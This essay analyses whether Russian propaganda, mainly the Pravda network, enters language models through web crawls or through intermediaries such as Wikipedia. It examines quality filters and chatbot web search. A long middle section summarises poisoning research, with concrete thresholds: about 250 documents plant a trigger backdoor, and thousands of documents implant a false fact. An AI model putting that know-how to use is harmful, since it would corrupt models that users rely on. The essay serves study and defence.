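Even with GPT-3's training-mix weights, one pass over a Wikipedia article would have to change the model as much as 39 passes over a Pravda page. There is no obvious reason it would. Training text usually carries no source label, so any difference has to come from the wording, the surrounding text or the stage of training.

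### What the calculation leaves out

Filtering changes the result most. The table's passes for Olmo 3 apply only to pages that survived its first filters and the removal of copies, and many of the 40,000 pages would be removed before then. At Olmo 3's usual survival rate for web pages, only about 3,300 of them would reach the final mix. About 64% of Wikipedia's documents reached it, and at that rate 85 of the 133 articles would. The extra effect needed then falls from 245 times to about 40. It would be lower if the filters removed propaganda more often than other web pages, and higher if they removed it less often.

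Wikipedia's text also appears on many other websites. In the Chinese data that Waight and colleagues studied, counting copies on other sites more than tripled the amount of Wikipedia text. Olmo 3's developers removed near-copies from the crawl, but one web copy of an article could remain, and the model would train on it seven times if it ranked in the top quality tier. If that happened to all 133 articles, the extra effect needed would fall to about three times. This is an extreme case, but it means the calculation can't rule out a larger role for Wikipedia.

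The difference between a link and a claim has the opposite effect, because many Pravda links support only routine facts. If only one linked article in ten repeats something false or slanted, every figure in the table's last column becomes ten times larger. Pravda pages also carry routine news, which would offset some of the increase. A count of Pravda links also misses any Kremlin claim that a Wikipedia editor repeats while citing TASS or no source.

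The answer also depends on the date and the language. In November 2024, a month before Olmo 3's web data ends, the 133 Wikipedia links would have outnumbered the 37 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl by more than three to one, although Olmo 3's older copy of Wikipedia probably had fewer links. The factor of 300 therefore applies to models trained on crawls from late 2025 or later. If a developer copied LLaMA's design, which combines Wikipedia in many languages with an English crawl, about 1,700 links would be relevant. The required factor would then be 24, and LLaMA's passes would reduce it to 11.

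The comparison covers only one propaganda network. Including the roughly 2.2 million different English pages from Russian state outlets makes direct crawling look far more important, but a fair count would then also have to include every Wikipedia article that relies on those outlets.

Finally, the calculation assumes that influence rises in proportion to the number of readings, but *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that learning can change abruptly when a small, fact-rich dataset is mixed into ordinary web text. If a model needs a minimum amount of exposure to learn a claim, a few dozen articles read less than once each might teach it nothing, while the same articles repeated in midtraining could be enough.

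## Whether quality filters let propaganda through

The break-even calculation for the Pravda network relied on the assumption that filters remove propaganda about as often as other web pages. If they removed it much more often, trusted intermediaries would be the main remaining route into a model's training data. About 85 of the Wikipedia articles with Pravda links would reach Olmo 3's training mix. Filters would have to keep only one in 470 of the 40,000 English Pravda pages, instead of the usual one in twelve, even for the two routes to supply equal numbers of pages.

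### How developers train a filter

No team can read billions of web pages, so developers train a small program, called a classifier, to help choose which ones to keep. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the standard method. Developers collect one set of text they consider good and another of ordinary web pages, then train the classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier scores every page in the crawl by how closely it resembles the good set, and the developers keep the highest-scoring fraction.

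None of these steps checks whether a page is true. What passes depends largely on which texts are chosen as good examples. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied two rebuilt filters to the same sample of web text. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 11–17% of sentences that named people, depending on the people's gender and origin, while the filter based on popular web links removed 33–45%.

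For GPT-3, OpenAI's good examples were Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. A page qualified for WebText if a Reddit post with at least three "karma", or net votes, linked to it, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The ordinary examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl. Instead of a fixed cutoff, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives a rule with an element of chance. The filter keeps a page if

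*random number > 1 − score*

The score runs from 0 to 1. The random number comes from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and a setting, α, controls how rare the large ones are. The chance of keeping a page is 1 ÷ (2 − score)^α. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, copied the rule with α set to 3 and kept 24% of pages. With α at 9, the strictest setting it lists, the rule would have kept 6%.

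| Page's score | Chance of keeping it, α = 3 | Chance of keeping it, α = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 42% |
| 0.98 | 94% | 84% |

A rule like this never excludes a large site completely. Even if all 40,000 Pravda pages scored zero, about 80 would pass the stricter setting.

### Filters built on Wikipedia

Another kind of filter measures how predictable a page is to a model of Wikipedia text. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a simple language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages. They calculated each page's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts its text. Low perplexity means a page reads like Wikipedia. They split the pages in each language into three equal groups by perplexity but deleted nothing on this basis, leaving that choice to users. Journalism and other well-written text ended up in the lowest-perplexity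 third. Blog comments and specialist forums sometimes fell into the highest, because their vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's.

Meta used this pipeline for the first LLaMA and added a classifier. Touvron and colleagues trained it to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, and discarded every page that it did not classify as a reference. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an open imitation of LLaMA's data, including the classifier. The developers extracted 38 million web addresses from English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages and trained a classifier on the individual words in them. They dropped every crawled page that scored below 0.25, which left about as much text as LLaMA had.

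Meta was less definite about later models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that its developers "experiment with" a classifier that recognises text Wikipedia would cite, and with slower classifiers trained on Llama 2's judgements of whether sample pages met quality requirements the developers had described to it. Meta does not disclose which classifier it used in the end, so nobody outside the company knows whether the RT article that Llama 3.1 reproduced had to pass a test based on Wikipedia's citations.

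### Filters built on instructions and lessons

The filters in the best-documented recent models rely less on Wikipedia. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested it as one of several sources of good text for the filter behind DCLM, a widely used web dataset. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the final filter uses two other sources: a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for chatbots, and the top-voted answers on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

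The *Olmo 3* developers added chatbot conversations to these examples. They ranked pages within topics, including "Politics", so a propaganda page about Ukraine is ranked against other political pages and not against chemistry lessons. They also repeated the top-scoring pages, so a propaganda page with a high score would appear more than once. It could appear again in midtraining, where high-scoring web pages make up 22% of the mix.

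FineWeb-Edu is a version of the FineWeb dataset filtered for educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) explain in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that a large language model scored sample pages from 0 to 5. The developers then trained a much smaller model to copy those scores, because running the large one on the whole crawl would cost too much. A page usually needs a score of at least 3 to pass. The small model has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. It can probably copy the large model's sense of style more easily than its knowledge of world events.

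Developers used several variants of these methods in 2025 and 2026. The good examples for *MiniCPM4* (2025) combined chatbot instructions, teaching materials and pages that a language model had rated highly. The developers of *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) removed all text that scored below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Beam, a language model scored thousands of pages in each subject area from 0 to 4. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developers then judged possible filters by this ratio:

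*efficiency = rise in the average score ÷ share of text removed*

Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. A filter chosen this way would target propaganda only if the judge's instructions led it to give propaganda low scores.

Much less is known about the largest commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports for strategies to keep harmful text out of training data, including quality filters. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, mentioned none.

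### Accuracy and quality scores

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether GPT-3's filter favours accurate news. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, using 80 million words each from Wikipedia, books and a public copy of WebText as good examples, and 240 million words from Common Crawl as ordinary ones. The rebuilt filter assigned 91.7% of samples left out of its training to the right group.

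The researchers then scored 9,900 articles from popular news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets it rates low. If the filter tracked accuracy, the first group should have scored higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085).

With so many articles, this null result is stronger evidence than usual. The researchers used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two groups at any score. If the test included all the articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about two percentage points, so the filter would have kept almost the same share of articles from reliable and unreliable outlets at any cutoff.

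One of the unreliable articles, which claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death, scored 0.93. Another, which dismissed the pandemic and accused the global elite of wanting to "cull the masses", scored 0.98. Under The Pile's rule, a page with a score of 0.98 had a 94% chance of being kept.

The ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles, so the experiment does not show how the filter scores a true and a false article on the same subject. It is still direct evidence on whether filters keep out propaganda sites, because that question is about outlets. A more serious limitation is that the outlets were popular news sites, which may be better written than an automated network such as Pravda.

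Topic and style affected the filter's scores far more than accuracy did. Gururangan and colleagues examined 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while writing in the first or second person lowered it by 5. Among English exam essays, those on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether students should learn ideas rather than facts averaged 0.04. Examiners' marks made little difference to the essays' scores.

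### State media and machine-translated pages

A filter like GPT-3's would probably keep a typical article from RT or TASS. Such an article is political, impersonal and fairly long, and all three features raised scores in these tests. It also resembles the newswire text that made up much of WebText.

*AboutMe* (2024) provides broader evidence that such filters favour news. It tested rebuilt filters on websites with an "About" page. When each filter kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, the one based on Reddit links kept 32% of pages from news and media sites, the one based on Wikipedia's citations kept 28%, and the imitation of GPT-3's filter kept 27%. A filter with no preference between subjects would have kept 10%. The experiment did not separate reliable outlets from unreliable ones, but a state broadcaster that writes like other broadcasters should benefit from the same preference.

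The results for GPT-3's filter may not apply to newer filters. Millions of Russian state media pages passed FineWeb's filtering, but FineWeb-Edu's classifier is much stricter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used it to score 100,000 random FineWeb pages, and the average was 1.19, far below the usual cutoff of 3. Most state media articles in FineWeb would probably score below the cutoff, as would most articles from reliable newspapers.

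It is harder to predict how quality filters will score machine-translated pages. The Pravda network copies both Telegram posts and state media articles, and the posts should score lower because they are shorter and less formal. Poor translation can also lower a page's score if it produces broken sentences. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that its model-based filter removed another 24.8% of documents, mostly for faults such as garbled text, sentence fragments and noise rather than for factual errors or poor opinions.

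A filter like this catches clumsy propaganda but not fluent propaganda. An isolated error such as "BRIKS" for BRICS is unlikely to matter much in an article of several hundred words, and operators can improve the rest of the writing with better translation software. Poor writing might explain why Llama reproduced nothing from the Doppelgänger site, but running the public Olmo 3 and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on saved Pravda pages and on ordinary news about the same events would give better evidence of whether quality filters let propaganda through.

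These filters do not seem to single out deliberate manipulation either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Olmo 3's filters removed planted text about as often as the ordinary text it replaced.

### When filters could favour intermediaries

Filters could still strengthen the case for intermediaries by removing news of every kind. According to *CuraWeb*, three subject categories make up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu, which leaves less room for areas such as law and business. Removing articles from RT and Reuters at the same rate doesn't change the balance between them. But developers often add Wikipedia separately, without applying the web filter to it, so its share of the remaining text on a war or an election grows as news is removed. On a narrow subject, the filter might also remove the only reliable report and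 leave a data void.

This effect depends on the filter's design. The Olmo 3 developers ranked pages within topics, so political text did not compete directly with lessons and textbooks, although their mix also gave much more weight to science and software. The Yuan3.0 Flash developers reduced the share of "low-value news", but the categories they had found over-represented were lifestyle, entertainment and sports.

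Writing in an encyclopedia's style gives a smaller advantage. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite the 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. About 6–7% of the pages went from failing to passing. Part of the problem lies with the language model that served as the original judge. On 100 pages chosen from those whose scores had changed most, human raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than that model's.

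A false claim therefore has a somewhat better chance of passing a quality filter in an encyclopedia article than in a rough propaganda post. But the advantage comes from the writing and does not require a trusted site, so the Social Design Agency's imitation encyclopedias could benefit as much as a mirror of the real Wikipedia.

### Whether a Wikipedia citation trains the filter

Wikipedia's editors may also influence which pages pass the classifier that Meta built for LLaMA, because any page they cite could become one of its examples of a good page. If a Pravda page is in the sample, the classifier learns to give slightly higher scores to words that are common on that page. Other pages with similar wording, including many on the same site, then become a little more likely to pass.

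The classifier uses a page's text, not its address, so it can favour a site only through the site's typical wording. Pravda articles share most of their vocabulary with other reports on the war, so any advantage their wording gave them would also go to BBC or Reuters articles about the same battle.

RedPajama's numbers allow an estimate of the effect. CheckFirst found 133 links to Pravda sites on English Wikipedia, out of roughly 38 million web addresses. If the developers chose their 300,000 pages at random, the expected number of Pravda pages among them is about one:

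*133 ÷ 38,000,000 × 300,000 ≈ 1*

Even this is probably too high, because CheckFirst counted the links in 2025 and RedPajama used a copy of Wikipedia from no later than April 2023. Counting the 1,907 links in all languages, but not the other references in those languages, gives 15 pages, or 0.005% of the good examples. For Pravda pages to make up 1% of the good examples, English Wikipedia would need about 380,000 links to the network, nearly 3,000 times as many as CheckFirst found there.

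Wikipedia's citations have a much greater effect taken together. Editors cite so many news articles that the filter gives high scores to news in general, as the 28% figure in *AboutMe* suggests. RT benefits even when editors cite the BBC, because those citations train the filter to favour the style both outlets use. A full estimate would also have to include Wikipedia's direct citations of RT, TASS and other state media, which could far outnumber its links to Pravda sites.

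This influence has probably declined, at least among open models, because neither Olmo 3's filter nor FineWeb-Edu's uses Wikipedia's citations to define quality.

English Wikipedia has 133 links to Pravda pages. Even if developers added every cited page to the training text, as with the Wikiref source, those links would bring in at most 133 Pravda pages, compared with about 3,300 from the general crawl.

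## How much text it takes to change what a model says

One objection to the case for intermediaries is that 1,907 Wikipedia links and 153 Community Notes are too few to change a model trained on trillions of tokens. The same objection applies to direct crawling, since only about 3,300 of the Pravda network's own English pages would reach a training mix like Olmo 3's.

This objection assumes that the effect of planted text depends on its share of the training data. If a model instead needs a fixed number of examples to learn something, the amount of other text hardly matters. Experiments suggest that a fixed number of examples can teach a model an arbitrary habit, but that the effect of a false claim also depends on the text that contradicts it.

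### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

The figure of 250 malicious documents that DFRLab cited comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. Each planted document contained a trigger phrase followed by several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger.

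With 250 planted documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest but needed no more planted documents. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of a 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of a 13-billion-parameter model's. If the attack had required the same share of training text in every model, the largest models would have needed about 5,400 documents.

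A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of planted examples, not their share of the training text. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 23 times as much text as their largest run.

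None of this shows that 250 articles could make a model say that the United States made biological weapons in Ukraine. An invented trigger phrase hardly occurs in ordinary text, so even a larger training set adds nothing that teaches the model to respond to it differently. But many documents about the laboratories in Ukraine deny the Russian claim, and a larger training set adds more of these denials.

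### Preferences and medical claims

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried to change what models say to everyone, without a trigger. They planted dialogues that favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. The dialogues made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens. The effect was still measurable after the models had been trained to follow instructions and behave safely. One 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas was smaller than California.

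A propagandist would struggle to supply 0.1% of a model's pretraining data today. For Olmo 3, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, more than all of English Wikipedia.

Graf and colleagues used smaller shares. They planted short dialogues that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model preferred the favoured company on new questions. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and without planted text it preferred that company about half the time. The table shows how far the planted text raised this rate:

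| Planted share of training tokens | Rise after pretraining | Rise after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The smallest share of planted text was about 520,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250 gibberish documents. This noticeably shifted the model's preferences, and a hundred times as much text less than doubled the effect. Most of the effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. Larger models lost more of it. The smallest kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Most propaganda would not have dialogue labels, and when the planted text had none, the largest model showed no effect after instruction training.

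These results are less alarming than those of Zhang and colleagues, though the two teams used different instruction data. Graf and colleagues also tested only three pairs of companies and reused the same 40 dialogues. Each dialogue was around 50 tokens long, so even the smallest share required repeating each one roughly 260 times. A developer's deduplication would remove many such copies.

However, planted beliefs survive rewriting better than gibberish does. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this process, it removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted beliefs.

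Medical falsehoods are closer to propaganda, because they contradict established facts. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while the models' scores on standard tests did not change. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system, calls this a significantly greater risk of medical harm, but the rise is modest, and the researchers measured it with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The unchanged test scores may matter more, because a developer who relied on them would not notice the problem.

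In a training set the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% is 59 million tokens. If the 3,300 surviving Pravda pages averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would supply about an eighteenth of that, spread over many subjects. A result from a single dataset can't show whether the effect depends on the share of tokens or their number. If it depends on the number, this comparison could understate the risk.

### Implanting one false fact

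Other researchers have measured how many documents it takes to make a model adopt a particular falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had language models write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a falsehood as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They tested 24 falsehoods, including the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F.

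The model typically began to adopt a falsehood after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a similar method that uses 10,000 documents per fact.

The model needed fewer documents to accept a more plausible falsehood. By 10,000 documents, it usually accepted plausible claims, such as that a golfer had turned down a rival tour. It kept repeating them when told that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against them for four turns. Its acceptance of more absurd claims remained fragile. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

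Fewer documents could have the same effect if the model was trained on them several times, at least for plausible claims. Varying the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the false fact, but it led the model to apply the fact more often to related problems. An operation that publishes many nearly identical versions of one story may therefore teach a model to repeat the story without changing much else that the model says.

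Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured the same gap between repeating a claim and using it. They trained eight models, with up to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests. After 500 per country, two of the smaller models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

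The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers in a game, in which a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after training on false statements than after training on true ones. A direct question can therefore overstate the influence of planted text. It can also miss some of that influence, because training on false statements changed some game results even for countries where the model still passed the direct test.

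Much less text can be enough if a developer makes it a larger share of the training data. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a Qwen model on 100 passages based on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The passages totalled only about 4,500 tokens, but the training run was so short that they made up 1.76% of it. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires said that police had arrested people for arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so an audit that searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

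### How contradiction changes the threshold

All these experiments made the false claim easier to learn than it would be in ordinary pretraining, because the researchers trained finished models on the planted text with little other text on the subject. Waight and colleagues did this with their 6,400 scripted articles. A real training set usually also contains true statements on the subject.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four Qwen models on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the atomic number of gold, and varied the proportion of false statements. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The rate was below half even with equal numbers of true and false statements, presumably because the models had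 already learned the correct answers.

This supports the view that propaganda does most damage where little reliable text exists. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which does not fit that view. But the researchers gave every fact the same mix of statements, while on the web an obscure subject has fewer true statements to begin with.

Later training does not necessarily correct a falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training some models on text that left out the countries with false capitals, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about the same countries restored the right answers, so a model apparently needs text that contradicts a false claim to stop repeating it.

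### What the thresholds mean for the Pravda network

The thresholds for false facts apply to one claim at a time, but counts of links and pages cover every subject a network writes about. The 133 English Wikipedia articles with Pravda links cover many subjects. Even if they all repeated the same false claim, it would appear about 700 times in training with 5.3 passes over Wikipedia, as in OLMo 2's heaviest midtraining run. That is well below the 2,000 documents at which Slocum and colleagues began to see an effect.

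The 3,300 surviving Pravda pages have the same problem. They would reach the threshold only if most of them repeated one claim.

Russian state outlets could reach it more easily. If they have about 2.2 million different English pages in web crawls, a narrative that appears on one page in a thousand is on about 2,200 pages. A claim they have promoted for years, such as the one about biological weapons, may well be that common, but many documents also dispute it.

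The objection that a few thousand links are too few is probably right about well-known disputes, if the links are the only route. It is weaker for an event that hardly anyone else has reported. The RT article that Llama memorised suggests that a model can pick up specific wording from far fewer than 2,000 documents. The experiments with implanted facts tested for a dependable change in answers, but fewer documents might still determine what a model says about someone like Jepp Hansen, the invented Danish pilot, when it has no other information.

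### Wikipedia snapshots

Even before the Pravda audit, researchers worried that malicious text could enter training data through Wikipedia. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that developers train on dated copies of the encyclopedia, called snapshots, which can preserve a malicious edit that volunteers soon remove from the site. They estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the text in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, a figure Zhang and colleagues call conservative.

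Souly and colleagues calculate that altering 6.5% of Wikipedia's text would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training set. This would require Wikipedia to make up about 4% of Dolma, which is close to its share of the first LLaMA's training mix but about 100 times its share of Olmo 3's. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, 6.5% of the Wikipedia text would be about 163 million tokens, or 0.003% of the total.

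Even that would be far more than the 1 to 5 million tokens that Slocum and colleagues needed to teach a model one false fact. An attack on this scale would therefore be a serious threat, even if Wikipedia got no extra weight in training.

The 6.5% estimate, however, describes how much of English Wikipedia an attacker could alter. If the altered text were spread evenly, that would be about 450,000 articles, more than 3,000 times the number of Pravda links there. The audit also found links that had stayed in the articles, not brief edits timed for a snapshot, so it provides no evidence that anyone has used this method for propaganda.

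### Whether a model can tell where its text came from

The comparison between the routes depends on how much a model learns from each exposure as well as on the number of exposures. The case for intermediaries would be much stronger if a model learned more from a sentence on Wikipedia than from the same sentence on a Pravda site, but the model would need some way to tell the two sources apart.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, point out that people judge a text partly by its source, while standard training treats every document as an equivalent sample. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. They left the domains out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

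A model with 1.6 billion parameters then did as well on a set of standard tests as one trained on 50% more text. Scrambled addresses also worked, so the benefit does not depend on the model recognising Wikipedia's name or having learned its reputation. The researchers concluded that source labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

Models can also learn something about sources without labels, because web addresses and site names sometimes appear in the text. When Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia's address in front of a prompt, even a model with standard training produced less toxic text. Addresses suggesting quiz or exam sites raised that model's test scores only from 55.7 to 55.8. The model seems to have associated Wikipedia with a polite style, which is different from accepting Wikipedia's claims more readily.

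### Learned trust in sources

Models can learn to trust a source when its statements carry a consistent label. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and marked each definition of an alias with one of two random strings. For example, a definition might equate "xyz" with Cleopatra. Definitions marked with one string agreed with other training text, in which xyz was a queen, while definitions marked with the other string did not.

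The model was then trained on definitions of new aliases, with no other text to check them against. It learned more from the definitions marked with the reliable string. No text explained what the strings meant, so the model must have learned which one was reliable from how well each string's earlier definitions had matched the other text. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

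When the reliable string was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its occasional false definitions more than the other string's occasional true ones. Rare falsehoods from a trusted intermediary whose site is usually right would have the same advantage, if the training text identified the site.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of labeling useful text when seven-eighths of the training data was junk. Without labels, the junk greatly reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored, unless training lasted much longer. Putting a special token, similar to a domain name, in front of the useful text reduced the damage. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can identify which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritize learning from them. But their junk was random information rather than false claims about the same subjects, so the experiment is stronger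 evidence about useful sources than about truthful ones.

Without labels, a model has only the text to go by. Slocum and colleagues tested whether signs of authority in the text matter. They rewrote their planted documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and respected, invented but believable, or missing. The model adopted the false facts equally well in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

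This experiment is the closest of the group to ordinary training, and it is evidence against the idea that text from a reputable source has more effect per exposure. None of the experiments suggests a difference as large as the factor of about 40 needed to break even after filtering.

If a developer added source labels to the training text, a false sentence on Wikipedia might influence the model more. The labels might also help the model keep claims from propaganda sites separate from the rest of what it learns, but Gao and colleagues did not test their method on false claims.

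### Training on denials

If a model learned the claim in a fact-check or a Community Note but not the denial, the correction would make the model more likely to repeat the propaganda.

The results from Krasheninnikov and colleagues give some reason for concern, because their models partly absorbed definitions from the unreliable source even though this made their answers slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the model linked an alias to a name just because the two appeared together. In a small further experiment, they replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not". The model did better with aliases from "is" statements than with those from "is not" statements when asked directly who an alias referred to, but not when asked about details such as the country where the person had lived. On the questions about details, "xyz is not Curie" may have worked much like "xyz is Curie", although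 the model may also have learned little from either.

The bushfire experiment, which used realistic text, had a more reassuring result. Tian and Rizoiu trained more copies of the model on corrected versions of the Facebook posts or on neutral text on other topics. The arson arrests appeared in 3 of 36 answers after the corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after the neutral text, compared with 15 after the false posts. The two-answer difference between the corrected posts and the neutral text is too small to show that the corrections did harm.

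The corrections helped on another measure. The researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether the reply fell on the right side of two thresholds. The reply was wrong in 48 of 96 cases after the corrected posts and in 68 after the neutral text. However, a corrected post can state the right facts without quoting the wrong ones, so it differs slightly from a note that says a story is fake.

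The wording of a correction also matters. In another test, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the description separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but said "arrests for arson" still led the model to assert such arrests in 58% of its answers. It never did so when the passages gave the wrong number but described the charges accurately. A fact-check that corrects a detail but keeps the propagandists' description could therefore still spread the main falsehood. A hypothetical example is a note saying that Armenia has five secret Pentagon laboratories, not thirteen.

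*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) argues that developers should deliberately train models on falsehoods that are explicitly labeled and paired with corrections, instead of filtering them out. On this view, a clear fact-check is useful training text because it contains both the claim and the correction. A filter that removed fact-checks for mentioning a Pravda site would remove some of the corrections a model needs.

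There are too few notes to have much effect. Even if the denials in the 25 or so Community Notes about payments to Hollywood celebrities had no effect on a model, it would need to be trained on each note 80 times to reach the 2,000 exposures at which implanted facts began to take hold. Longer fact-checks matter more, because a famous false story can appear in hundreds of news reports that deny it.

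## Whether chatbots that search the web favour reputable sites

Training text rarely includes the name of the site it came from, which limits how much a site's reputation can affect a model's weights. When a chatbot searches the web, a search engine ranks the pages, and the model usually receives each page's title and address along with its text. A false claim on a well-regarded site could therefore have an advantage in web search that it lacks in training.

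### From a question to a citation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine. The chatbot and its search engine go through six steps:

| Step | What happens | How a site's standing can count |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns the question into one or more searches | Hardly at all, unless the model adds a site's name |
| Index | The search engine looks through the pages its crawler has stored | A site that blocks the crawler drops out, however good it is |
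| Ranking | The search engine puts the matching pages in order | Links from other sites can move a page up |
| Selection | The chatbot picks a few results to open | The site's name appears beside each result |
| Reading | The model combines the pages and settles conflicts between them | A familiar name may get more weight |
| Citation | The chatbot attaches links to its answer | A well-known site may get the link when several pages agree |

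The search engine's preferences determine which pages reach the model, and the model's own preferences affect how it uses them. Here, a model prefers a source if the source's name alone makes the model more likely to choose or repeat information from that source.

Citation counts reflect both the chatbot's preference and the search engine's ranking. A chatbot that often cites Wikipedia may favour the name, or Wikipedia may be near the top of most search results. To isolate the model's preference, researchers have to keep the content the same and change only the names.

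### What the search engine lets through

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, studied the citations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2025. According to its report *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), Claude searches with Brave, Gemini uses Google's index, and OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google. A site's rank on Google may therefore be a poor guide to how likely Claude is to find it.

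When FDD asked for casualty figures, Claude cited the Pravda network. Google's first 100 results for the same question included no Pravda pages. ChatGPT cited Al Mayadeen, which FDD calls a Hezbollah mouthpiece, on questions about Taiwan's defences, a ceasefire in Gaza and Europe's energy supply. Al Mayadeen did not appear in Google's first 100 results for those questions.

This could mean that chatbots find sites that search engines rank low, but the comparison is not close enough to show this. Claude doesn't search Google, and chatbots often write their own queries instead of passing on the user's words. A fair comparison would run the chatbot's actual queries on the search engine it used.

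Whether a chatbot can read a site can also matter more than the site's reputation. FDD cites a count by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. State media usually leave their pages open. Wikipedia also benefits from the blocking, because it is free to read and summarises reporting from newspapers that chatbots can't open.

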